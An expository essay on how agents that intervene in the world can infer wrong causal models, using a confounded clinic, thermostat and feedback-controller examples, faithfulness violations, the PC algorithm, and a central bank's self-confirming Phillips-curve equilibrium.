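# Dangers of agents acting on causal models they discovered while intervening in the world

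## How causes are inferred from data, and what changes when the learner also acts

Causal discovery is the inference of causes from data gathered by observing a system or experimenting on it. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) lists uses in genomics, ecology, epidemiology, neuroscience and clinical medicine, often where the decisive experiment would cost too much, take too long or be unethical. The result is usually a causal graph, which is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops.

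An agent is a system, such as a person, an institution or an AI system, that chooses actions, sees the results and chooses again. Causal knowledge is useful to agents because each choice rests on some belief about what will follow from it. But agents also produce much of the data they learn from. The guarantees of causal discovery methods depend on assumptions about how the data arose, and an agent's own behaviour can break those assumptions without any obvious sign in the data. The agent may then hold a causal model that fits everything it has seen but wrongly predicts what its next action will do.

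### Seeing a treatment and setting it

A structural causal model is a causal graph together with an equation and a noise term that set the value of each variable. The noise stands for everything outside the model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a clinic as their example. It has three variables: the patient's age U, spread evenly between 0 and 1; the treatment X, either 0 or 1; and recovery Y, which is 1 if the patient recovers. Two equations describe the clinic:

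- X = 1 if U < 0.8, and otherwise X = 0
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.2X, and otherwise Y = 0

Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone except the oldest fifth of patients. Patients recover if their age is below a cut-off, which is 0.4 under treatment 0 and 0.2 under treatment 1. (The original leaves the size of the treatment's effect open; a difference of 0.2 keeps the arithmetic easy.) Treatment 0 is better because the fifth of patients aged between 0.2 and 0.4 recover only under it, and the choice makes no difference for everyone else.

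Now suppose privacy rules keep ages out of the records. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are old, and a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recover. An observer therefore sees P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.25.

Setting the treatment is a different operation. The expression do(X=0) means replacing the equation for X with X = 0 and leaving the other equation unchanged. Everyone, young and old, then gets treatment 0, and 40% recover. Under do(X=1), 20% recover.

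| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients whose physicians chose it | 0% | 25% |
| Recovery if every patient gets it | 40% | 20% |

The records rank the treatments in the wrong order, and a larger sample would not correct this because the figures in the top row are exact. Age is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. It affects both which treatment people get and whether they recover.

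The physicians in this example chose a treatment for every patient and saw the results, but their records are not records of interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer decide its value. Here, age decided every prescription. Most of the trouble agents get into with causal models starts from this difference between acting and intervening.

### What the methods take for granted

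Causal discovery infers a causal graph from data, so it needs rules that connect the graph's arrows with statistical dependence. The basic rule is called d-separation. Dependence can travel along a path of arrows whichever way they point. Holding B fixed, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B, blocks a path that runs through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A path through a collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), is blocked unless B or one of its effects is held fixed. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Two variables are d-separated given a set of other variables if every path between them is blocked when that set is held fixed.

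The causal Markov condition is the assumption that d-separated variables are statistically independent, so every dependence needs a causal explanation. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, traces it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and thinks it is plausibly true in general, provided the variables are sensibly chosen. It fails, for example, if an analyst enters temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the two variables are perfectly dependent and no causal arrow explains why.

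Faithfulness is the converse condition, that variables are independent only where the graph makes them so. It does not always hold. Suppose an hour of exercise burns 400 kilocalories and also makes a person eat 400 more. Exercise then affects the day's energy balance along two paths that cancel, and the two variables are independent. Weinberger writes the general case as M = βX + noise and Y = αX + γM + noise, with exact cancellation when α = −βγ. A false graph, X → M ← Y, implies exactly the independences that appear in the data, so no independence test can show that it is wrong. If X is exercise, M is food intake and Y is energy balance, the false graph has energy balance driving food intake, which implies that eating less would leave the balance unchanged.

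The standard defence of faithfulness is that it fails only if α takes one exact value out of a continuum, which is very improbable. Weinberger points out that this also assumes something about how the parameters get their values, and that the argument fails if something tunes them.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. The clinic example without ages shows what can happen when this assumption fails. The FCI algorithm does not need the assumption and can sometimes detect a hidden common cause, but it often cannot determine whether one variable causes another, the two share a hidden common cause, or both.

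Stationarity is the assumption that the mechanisms producing the data stay the same while the agent learns and acts. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often violating this assumption leads a test to find influence where there is none. They trained learning agents in two games and paired agents from separate runs that had never interacted. They then tested for influence within each pair using transfer entropy, which is roughly how much one series' past helps to predict the next step of another. All the agents explored less as training went on, so all the series drifted. The test reported influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other, where a sound test would report it in about 5%. Shuffling one series only within blocks of training time, which preserved the drift, lowered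 the rates to 5.25% and 5.50%. With four learners in a game, the same correction still left a false positive rate of 9.8%. Any two drifting series will produce this error, including series from learning agents, which drift by default.

Selection bias is a related hazard in which a case's chance of entering the data depends on its features, as when a clinic keeps files only on patients who come back.

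In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage violated assumptions do. They ran twelve discovery algorithms through more than 70,000 experiments on simulated data, under eight kinds of violation. According to their own table, none of the twelve is designed for hidden confounders or measurement error. The newer methods, which search for a graph by gradient descent, still held up reasonably well except when the variables were rescaled, so a violated assumption doesn't necessarily ruin the graph. But the data in these tests were generated before any algorithm saw them, so no learner's choices had affected them.

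### From independences to arrows

The oldest widely used method is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and which carries their first initials. Glymour and colleagues illustrate it with four variables in the pattern X → Z ← Y, Z → W. To make this concrete, let rain (X) and a sprinkler on a timer (Y) both wet the soil (Z), and let wet soil make the grass grow (W). The algorithm gets only a table of measurements and proceeds like this:

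1. It joins every pair of variables with a plain line, six lines in all.
2. It deletes the line between any two variables that are independent outright. Rain and sprinkler are, so their line goes.
3. It deletes the line between any two variables that become independent once it holds a neighbour fixed. Among plots with equally wet soil, neither rain nor sprinkler has any bearing on growth. Two more lines go, and further tests with larger sets remove nothing.
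4. It looks for colliders. Rain and sprinkler both connect to soil but not to each other, and they were independent without soil being fixed. Had soil been the middle of a chain or fork, they would have been dependent. So the arrows must meet: rain → soil ← sprinkler.
5. It directs the remaining lines so that no new collider appears. An arrow from growth to soil would make a collider with rain, which step 4 would have caught. Hence soil → growth.

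The algorithm has recovered the whole graph without anyone intervening in the garden. This result holds under conditions that *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists as the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and correct decisions from every independence test. Glymour and colleagues add that the samples must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the guarantee applies in the limit of infinite data.

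PC performs badly outside these conditions. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) describes a case in which PC finds the right lines but gets arrowheads wrong however much data it receives, because the part of faithfulness that governs arrowheads fails. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that with limited data, a single wrong test can alter the entire graph. Under faithfulness alone, there is also no bound on the probability of error at a given sample size and no confidence interval for the structure. Glymour and colleagues suggest rerunning the algorithm on resampled data and distrusting any result that varies widely, but they note that a stable result may also be wrong. A user who treats the graph as a finding rather than an estimate will therefore be too confident in it.

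### Several graphs, one experiment

In the garden, the sprinkler did most of the work. Take it away and only rain, soil and growth are left. PC deletes the line between rain and growth, finds no collider, and stops with two undirected lines. Three graphs remain:

- rain → soil → growth
- growth → soil → rain
- rain ← soil → growth

All three graphs imply the same single independence, between rain and growth among plots with equally wet soil, so testing independences cannot distinguish them, however much observational data there is. Such graphs are Markov equivalent. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya, 2023) starts from the general rule that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same lines, ignoring arrowheads, and the same colliders between variables that have no line joining them. A person can reject the second graph because they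 know that grass does not make rain, but an algorithm given unlabelled columns cannot, and neither can an agent in a system it has never encountered. Some methods can tell equivalent graphs apart by assuming more about the equations, for instance that they are linear with noise that does not follow a bell curve.

One experiment can identify the right graph if someone sets the soil's moisture by hand and observes rain and growth. If only growth responds, the first graph is right; if only rain responds, the second is; if both respond, the third is. Setting the rain instead could leave the question open, because if the soil didn't respond, the second and third graphs would both remain possible. Setting a variable reveals the direction of the lines between it and the variables left alone, so setting the soil's moisture is more informative here because both lines connect to it.

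An agent that can intervene is much better placed to infer causes than an analyst who can only observe. Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues proved in 2006 that for N variables, with N greater than two, N − 1 experiments are enough when each randomises at most one variable, a result that *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) discusses. Choosing each experiment based on the results of the previous one can reduce the number much further. If the links whose direction is still unknown form one long path, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the path's length, whereas a plan fixed in advance needs a number proportional to the length.

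These counts assume ideal, or hard, interventions, which force a variable to a value and cut every arrow into it, as when the gardener holds the soil at one moisture level whatever the weather. Many real actions are softer. They change how a variable behaves, but its usual causes still affect it. The simplest kind is a shift, such as adding a litre of water to each plot, which raises the moisture everywhere but doesn't stop rain from affecting it. Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, argue that the best choice between hard and soft interventions depends heavily on the set-up and on what the experimenter can assume, and that randomly assigning values is sometimes impossible or unethical.

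Some actions also change variables they were not aimed at. Researchers call these off-target or "fat-hand" interventions. If the gardener's hose water contains fertiliser, it changes both moisture and growth directly, and the gardener will attribute the fertiliser's effect to the moisture. Real cases include CRISPR gene editing, which can alter genes other than the intended one, and many interventions in psychology. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) gives an algorithm that still finds the right graph, with a provable limit on the number of interventions. To use it, the learner must know in advance how likely each action is to hit just one variable in each linked pair, and must observe afterwards which variables the action hit. Knowing the likelihoods in advance is realistic for gene editing, because a gene's sequence gives information about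 which other genes are at risk. An agent experimenting in an unfamiliar setting will often have neither kind of information.

### When the learner makes its own data

Unlike an ordinary analyst, who studies data that others produced, an acting agent produces its own, so the data reflect its control over the system, its reasons for acting and other people's reactions to it. An action counts as do(X=x) only if nothing that affects the outcome also affected the choice. Choosing by coin toss meets this standard, but considered decisions usually do not, and better-informed decisions tend to fall further short of it.

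Control can violate faithfulness, because an agent that keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature, makes the causes it counteracts look irrelevant. Weinberger repeats an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel in which city planners improve the roads, expect more speeding, and hire just enough extra police to offset it. Road quality then shows no relation to traffic deaths, although it affects them. The planners intend this result, so faithfulness can't be defended here by calling the cancellation improbable.

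Control can also make a treatment appear to do nothing, even when the confounder is in the data. In the clinic, this happens if the observer is given everybody's exact age. The physicians follow their age rule without exception, so patients of the same age all get the same treatment. Treatment and recovery are then trivially independent given age, and PC deletes the line between them. The observer, who previously believed in the wrong treatment, now believes that treatment has no effect. Weinberger mentions deterministic relationships as another way for faithfulness to fail, and an agent that applies a fixed rule creates one each time it acts.

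The agent's reasons for acting can violate causal sufficiency. If it acts on a factor that also affects the outcome but isn't recorded, such as age when privacy rules exclude it, that factor is a hidden confounder. People's reactions can violate stationarity. When doctors change their treatment because of a risk score, the relationship from which the score was learned no longer holds. This is a performative effect, a change in the world caused by deploying a prediction or decision rule about it. The agent's earlier choices also determine which situations it meets next, which is a form of selection bias.

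These problems have no general solution yet. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and reward, and *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) calls causal discovery over time in this setting an open problem, partly because observations close in time are correlated and the data come from the agent's own policy. According to *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), current methods that combine causal inference with reinforcement learning assume that the causal mechanisms do not change.

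An agent can also go wrong by treating its own action as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices predicts that an opened box contains the prize. Without access to the prize's location, the model then picks a box at random, conditions on that pick as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picked. The true probability is one half. Treating the pick as an intervention, do(A=a), gives the correct answer because the model no longer infers the prize's location from its own choice. But Ortega and colleagues stress that this calculation requires knowing the causal structure, so an agent that is still learning the structure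 lacks part of what it needs to make the correction.

### Why the error costs an agent more

A forecaster at the clinic who has never heard of confounding might believe that treatment 1 is better. This false causal belief does not make the forecaster less accurate at predicting recoveries from the treatment on each patient's chart. The forecasts, 0% and 25%, are exactly right and stay right as long as the physicians keep to their rule.

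An agent that chooses treatments using the same figures puts everyone on treatment 1. Out of a thousand patients, it expects 250 recoveries and gets 200, when it could have had 400. The figures were true under the physicians' rule, which the agent has replaced. More generally, an agent picks the option with the best predicted result, and it is more likely to pick an option it overrates than one it underrates. Its mistakes therefore tend to be concentrated in the actions it takes, whereas a forecaster makes mistakes on whatever cases happen to arise.

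The obvious response to the shortfall of 50 recoveries is to lower the estimate for treatment 1 from 25% to 20%. The new estimate is correct, but it is still higher than the agent's estimate of zero for treatment 0, so the agent keeps giving every patient treatment 1. Every later result then agrees with what the agent believes, and half of the possible recoveries continue to be lost. An agent with some doubt about its estimates might give treatment 0 to ten patients picked at random. On average four of them would recover, and the chance that none did, leaving the false belief intact, is about 0.6%.

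## A thermostat that hides the causes it controls

The clinic's records were misleading because they left out the patients' ages. Successful control violates faithfulness, so it can mislead even an agent that has recorded every relevant variable.

Take a house whose owner wants it at 20 °C. The set-up comes from a blog exercise, *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), with numbers added here. T is the outdoor temperature, H is the number of degrees the heating adds, and I is the indoor temperature. Each morning the owner reads the outdoor thermometer and sets the heating to make up the difference:

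- H = 20 − T + e₁
- I = T + H + e₂

The term e₁ is the owner's imprecision, and e₂ covers draughts, cooking and the like. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 degrees for the outdoor temperature and 0.2 for each error term. Substituting the first equation into the second removes T, leaving I = 20 + e₁ + e₂.

The indoor temperature is therefore independent of the outdoor temperature, which is one of its two direct causes. Its correlation with the other cause, the heating, is only 0.03. The only strong correlation, −0.999, is between the outdoor temperature and the heating.

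Given unlimited data, the PC algorithm deletes the line between outdoor and indoor temperature and keeps the lines connecting each to heating. Because the two temperatures are independent without conditioning on heating, PC then points both arrows at heating (outdoor → heating ← indoor). With only a thousand readings, a correlation of 0.03 is too small to detect, so PC will probably delete the line between heating and indoor temperature as well. In both graphs, heating does not warm the house.

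An analyst who already knows that indoor temperature is the effect can regress it on the other two variables and recover the right coefficients, 1 and 1. As noted in the exercise, this works only while control is imperfect, so that on two days with the same weather the owner sets the heating slightly differently and the house ends up warmer or cooler by that amount. With a thousand readings, the estimate for heating has a standard error of about 0.03. If the owner became a hundred times more precise, the standard error would be about 3 and the estimate would be useless.

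### A controller that never measures the disturbance

The owner has to measure the outdoor temperature and know exactly how it affects the house. An ordinary thermostat does neither. It compares the room's temperature with the target and responds to the difference. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller of this kind. P is the controlled variable (the room's temperature), R is its target, O is the controller's output (the heating), and D is the disturbance, meaning everything else that affects P. Two equations connect them:

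- dO/dt = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

The output rises while P is below the target and falls while P is above it, at a speed set by the gain k. Engineers call such a controller integrating, because its output is a running total of past errors. Kennaway set k to 100, held R at 0 and let D vary smoothly and randomly over about a second, a hundred times slower than the controller's response. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

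| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in runs of this length. By that threshold, the variables that affect each other directly look unrelated, and the only visible correlation is between two variables with no direct link.

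The first equation implies that P equals −1/k times the output's rate of change when R is zero. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because it rises through each level about as often as it falls through it. So the output is uncorrelated with the controlled variable, P, at any gain.

The other two figures follow from this. D equals P − O, and O and P have zero covariance, so the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's run, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. This small correlation comes from the disturbance that the controller did not remove, so better control would shrink it. O equals P − D, and since P hardly moves, the output is almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

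Measuring most of the disturbance does not help much. Kennaway split D into a measured part, which had 90% of the variance, and an unmeasured part. The output plus the whole disturbance equals P exactly, but the output plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with P, because the unmeasured part still varied much more than P did.

### How often do causes cancel?

The house with the outdoor thermometer has causal paths that cancel, like the exercise that makes a person eat more. Outdoor temperature affects the room directly, with a coefficient of 1, and through the heating, with a coefficient of −1 × 1. The standard example is the contraceptive pill, which promotes blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, another cause of clots.

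The standard defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation is very improbable, rests on a theorem by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. In linear models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible values, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. To conclude that violations never happen, one must also assume that a set with no volume has zero probability. Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, observes that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give no argument for this assumption. Applied generally, it would make us certain in advance that no two quantities are ever equal.

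The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover object that people often aim for cancellation, as the city planners did with their roads and police. Hoover concludes that where policymakers succeed, such cases are "common, not infinitely rare". *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) makes a similar argument about evolution. Sea slugs in estuaries live in water whose salinity changes with the tides. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal balance steady over a wide range, so internal and external salinity are independent although one affects the other. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so balanced ones are heavily over-represented. Andersen compares this with rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers, but which people encounter all the time because nobody picks numbers at random.

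Steel nevertheless defends faithfulness. He argues that cancellation is likely only if there is both selection, a process that pushes the parameters towards cancelling values, and homogeneity, the absence of other influences that push them away. Cartwright and Hoover establish only selection, and Steel thinks homogeneity is rare in societies and wild populations, where the strength of an effect depends on many shifting factors. He grants an exception for gene knockout experiments, because laboratory strains are nearly uniform and, when researchers disable one gene, a second with a similar function sometimes takes over.

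This seems a good answer for a planner who sets a policy once and hopes the balance holds, but it is much less convincing for feedback. Kennaway's controller has no balance to drift, because the output keeps changing until the error is gone, whatever caused it. The zero correlation between output and controlled variable does not depend on k taking any special value. Weinberger therefore argues that the measure-zero argument doesn't apply to such systems. He adds that real policymakers often act more like a thermostat than like someone solving for the right coefficients, for example by waiting until traffic deaths rise and then hiring more police. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) also calls cancellation "very likely" in practice, because engineering and evolution both produce control systems.

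Cancellation can hide a cause even when it isn't exact. Suppose the owner of the house offsets only 99.9% of the outdoor variation. Faithfulness then technically holds, but the correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature is 0.018, and 12,000 readings would give only about an even chance of detecting it.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common such near-violations are in systems with no controller. They generated random linear models with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. They then checked whether any correlation that should be nonzero according to the graph, including those with other variables held fixed, fell below a threshold. About 90% of the models had at least one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. Very roughly,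 a test needs 10,000 observations to detect a correlation of 0.01 and a million to detect one of 0.001.

Some of these near-violations involve causes so weak that missing them does little harm. But when Uhler and colleagues excluded coefficients close to zero, this reduced near-violations in sparse graphs and hardly changed them in dense ones, where strong effects can cancel along many paths. *When Dependence Disappears* describes another way to hide a cause, which needs no tuning. If predators suppress their prey's growth in one phase of a cycle and have the opposite effect in the other, predator numbers and prey growth can look almost independent over the whole cycle.

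### The case for choosing the right time scale

Weinberger accepts that control systems are everywhere and violate faithfulness, but denies that this is a problem for causal inference. His main example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage reduces the supply of steam. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the supply increases.

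A brief change in the engine's load alters its speed a moment later but has no effect on it much later. In a graph with a separate copy of each variable for every moment, a chain of arrows leads from the load at moment 0 to the speed at moment 100, yet the two are uncorrelated. Weinberger considers this a genuine violation of faithfulness, but one that appears only when someone applies a short-run model to the long run.

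Weinberger would instead use a short-run model for the engine before it settles and a long-run model, with some different arrows, for the engine once it has settled. In the short run, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms. In the long run, the load determines how much steam the engine needs and therefore the angle at which the arms must settle, and that angle determines the speed. The long-run model should include lasting changes in load, which affect the long-run speed, and leave out brief ones, which don't. Similarly, Weinberger says that switching on an oven is not a cause of the long-run temperature in a room with a thermostat. He suggests that these failures of faithfulness make causal reasoning possible, because without them every small disturbance would affect everything else.

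Kennaway's controller partly supports this. Its output looks unrelated to P, but the output's rate of change is perfectly correlated with P, so frequent and precise readings would reveal the link. Kennaway uses a capacitor to show how readings taken too far apart would miss it. A capacitor's current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage, but as the interval between readings grows beyond the time over which the voltage varies, every statistical measure of the connection between current and voltage tends to zero.

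The long-run model has a different limit. It holds only while the regulator is working. It correctly leaves out the oven, but it cannot predict what the oven would do in a room without a thermostat, which an agent considering removing the thermostat needs to know. Weinberger comes close to this point when he writes that if police hiring responded to traffic deaths automatically and without delay, the effect of better roads on speeding might no longer be a fixed quantity that a planner could rely on. Economists have a similar worry about policies such as a central bank's.

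### Which violations leave a trace

Some violations of faithfulness can be detected without knowing the true graph. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, call a violation detectable if no causal graph implies exactly the independences in the data. A violation is undetectable if a wrong graph implies exactly those independences, because the data then look as if faithfulness holds.

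In one of their detectable cases, a bomber is about to press a button when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and whether he presses at all affects whether the bomb goes off. But the explosion is independent of the bite, whether or not the choice of hand is held fixed. No graph of the three variables (the bite, the hand he uses, if any, and the explosion) implies both independences while keeping the two dependences.

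Zhang and Spirtes prove that an undetectable violation requires a triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly linked, with effects that cancel. The proof assumes the causal Markov condition and that the true graph has no superfluous arrows. The house is such a triangle, and the wrong graph, outdoor → heating ← indoor, fits its data exactly. The contraceptive pill example is also such a triangle if the data cover only the pill, pregnancy and clots. Recording a variable on the indirect path can break the triangle. For the pill, Zhang and Spirtes suggest the speed of blood flow, through which pregnancy promotes clots. In the house, radiator temperature might serve the same purpose.

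They also describe a version of PC that uses such checks, called conservative PC. Ordinary PC determines whether two arrows meet at a variable from a single set of variables that makes the outer two independent. Conservative PC checks other such sets too and leaves the edges undirected if the results conflict. In simulations it was more accurate than PC at moderate sample sizes, even when faithfulness held, because it also leaves edges undirected when faithfulness is nearly violated.

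Researchers disagree about thermostats. Zhang and Spirtes class them as detectable, using a model in which the furnace affects the temperature soon afterwards but not much later. Kennaway maintains that his controllers' data always fit some graph, but never the right one. Andersen thinks a thermostat is too simple to represent the regulation found in living things. Much of the disagreement depends on which variables the data contain and when they were measured. With a single reading of each variable at each moment, and enough data to detect the correlation of 0.043, the data from Kennaway's first controller fit the graph output → disturbance ← controlled variable, which for a house would mean that the furnace and the room temperature cause the weather.

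### Removing a safeguard that works

Suppose an agent runs the house and studies its own log to save money on heating, which is expensive. In the log, the indoor temperature is almost unrelated to the amount of heating and unrelated to the weather. The agent may therefore conclude that heating doesn't warm the house and that cold weather doesn't cool it. Each false belief makes the other more plausible. If the agent turns the heating off, the indoor temperature becomes T + e₂, and on a freezing day the house falls from 20 °C to about zero.

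This is a prediction from the algebra, not a recorded incident, but it applies beyond houses. Steel's road planners could find that neither better roads nor extra police are related to traffic deaths, and cut the police. People in a cold house would notice the mistake within hours and could easily warm the house again, but the planners would learn of their mistake through additional deaths.

Unlike an outside analyst, the agent knows its own rule. If it sets the heating from the outdoor thermometer alone, it can reject any graph with an arrow from indoor temperature to heating. A feedback controller can't reject that arrow, because its heating does depend on the indoor temperature. A more general warning sign is a variable that barely moves while something that ought to affect it moves a lot, especially if the agent's output follows the disturbance almost perfectly in the opposite direction.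 In the house, the outdoor temperature varies about eighteen times as much as the indoor temperature. But better insulation could also keep the indoor temperature steady, so the log alone doesn't show whether the heating is responsible.

### Disturbing the system to find what it controls

Mazaheri and colleagues prove that experiments that set variables directly, called hard interventions, can recover the whole causal graph even where paths cancel. They argue that changing a variable always visibly affects at least one of the variables it directly causes, because at least one of them can be reached by only one path, so no other path can cancel the effect. To uncover a link that another path masks, the experimenter also fixes a variable on the masking path. In the house, this means holding the heating constant and waiting for the weather to change. The number of experiments grows with the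 square of the number of variables. The proof assumes no hidden confounders and no loops, and they tested the method only on synthetic data.

For an agent that doubts its own safeguard, this remedy has an awkward feature. Holding the heating constant means suspending control, which is the dangerous step. The test for controlled variables, which Kennaway takes from William T. Powers's work on behaviour as a form of control, leaves the controller running:

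1. Pick a variable that may be under control, and a disturbance that ought to affect it through some known mechanism.
2. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves about as much as expected, nothing is controlling it against this disturbance.
3. If it stays put or moves much less than expected, look for something else that changed in the opposite direction. This is probably the controller's output.

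The result can easily mislead someone who doesn't know what to look for. Kennaway's example is a candle placed next to a thermostat. The thermostat senses the warmth and reduces the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a mechanism that lets the furnace detect candles.

The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle, and of a kind that the controller responds to. The owner who looks only at the outdoor thermometer would not respond to a portable heater, and the room would get warmer. Forcing the controlled variable itself to a new value is less informative, because a weak attempt only adds another disturbance and a strong one overwhelms the controller and puts the system in a state it never normally enters. Even a clear result may not show exactly which quantity the controller measures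 or what its target is.

With a feedback thermostat, the test can also measure how much effect the safeguard has. Suppose the agent brings in a portable heater that would warm the room by 2 degrees on its own. Once the temperature settles, the room is still at 20 °C and the main heating has fallen by 2 units. If the main heating had no effect, the room would be at 22 °C. So, provided nobody has opened a window, 2 units of main heating must warm the room by 2 degrees.

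## A central bank that learned from data its own policy had made

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rate and revises its policy as it learns. It learns mostly from records of an economy that it has been steering. If its causal model is wrong, its policy can produce data that make the model look right.

The standard case concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation (the rate at which prices rise) to be high when unemployment is low. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* recounts how Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found such a curve in American data in 1960. They taught that policymakers could use it to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but warned that the curve would change shape in the longer run. Within a decade policymakers had widely adopted the advice. Inflation rose, but on average unemployment did not fall.

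Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman explained this with the natural rate of unemployment, the level to which unemployment returns once people correctly expect inflation. Suppose workers agree to wages expecting 2% inflation, and prices then rise by 5%. Wages are now lower relative to prices than anyone expected, so firms hire more. Once workers expect 5%, they ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear. On this theory, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment.

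### How a wrong model comes to fit

Thomas Sargent's book *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) asks what happens to a government that does not know this theory and learns from data instead. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* works through the book's simplest example. Two equations describe the economy, with all figures in per cent:

- unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + v₁
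- inflation = target + v₂

The natural rate is 5, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The shocks v₁ and v₂ are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The public understands the government's policy, so expected inflation equals the target.

The government leaves expectations out of its model. It believes that unemployment = a + b × inflation + error, and estimates a and b by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors. It then picks the inflation target that minimises unemployment squared plus inflation squared, which, given its model, is −ab/(1 + b²).

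Suppose the inflation target starts at zero and everybody expects zero inflation. Only the shock v₂ moves inflation, and each point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point, so the fitted line is unemployment = 5 − inflation. The government concludes that 2.5% inflation would bring unemployment down to 2.5%, and raises its inflation target to 2.5%. The public expects this, so unemployment stays at 5%. The new data fit a line with the same slope but an intercept of 7.5, for which the best target is 3.75%. Each further round halves the target's remaining distance to 5%, where the process stops.

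At 5% inflation, the fitted line is unemployment = 10 − inflation. It predicts 5% unemployment, which is what the government gets. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which an agent's beliefs fit all the data its own behaviour produces but are wrong about what other behaviour would produce. The agent that put every patient in the clinic on treatment 1 also ended up in one. Ignoring the shocks, the government's loss is 5² + 5² = 50. At zero inflation, once the public expected it, unemployment would still be 5% and the loss would be 25. But the fitted line predicts 10% unemployment at zero inflation, and so a loss of 100.

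The outcome gets worse if the government instead regresses inflation on unemployment and inverts the fitted line to estimate how inflation affects unemployment. A least-squares slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. The covariance here is −0.09. Inflation has a variance of 0.09, but unemployment has a variance of 0.18 because both shocks affect it. The slope is therefore −0.5, and once the line is inverted, each point of inflation appears to lower unemployment by two points. Inflation then looks like an effective way to reduce unemployment, and the government settles on an inflation rate of 10%.

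| | Unemployment regressed on inflation | Inflation regressed on unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Believed effect of one more point of inflation on unemployment | −1 | −2 |
| Unemployment expected at zero inflation | 10% | 25% |
| Average inflation | 5% | 10% |
| Average unemployment | 5% | 5% |

Each government's line is the best fit to the data its policy generates, given the direction in which it chose to run the regression. The government with 10% inflation could find a sign of trouble by running the regression the other way, which would give a slope of −1 instead of the −2 it believes, but the government with 5% inflation has no such clue.

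### The one error

When inflation is 5%, the government's line is the true Phillips curve with expected inflation held at 5%. QuantEcon points out that the government's model is correct about everything the government observes, and that the government's only mistake is to treat the public's expectations as independent of its own rule.

In 1976 Robert Lucas made this into a general objection, which economists call the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so economists who compare policies using a model that holds behaviour fixed will give bad advice. Lucas conceded that the large economic models of the time forecast well, but denied that this was evidence that their equations would stay the same when a government intervened.

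The error is unusual because the government's data contain a valid experiment. Nothing that affects unemployment also affects v₂, so v₂ is as good as randomly assigned, and the slope of −1 correctly measures the effect of changing inflation while expectations stay fixed. But expectations change when the government changes its target. Raising the target by one point lowers unemployment by one point through inflation and raises it by one point through expectations, so the total effect is zero. The estimate is correct for surprise changes in inflation, which the government cannot repeat as a policy.

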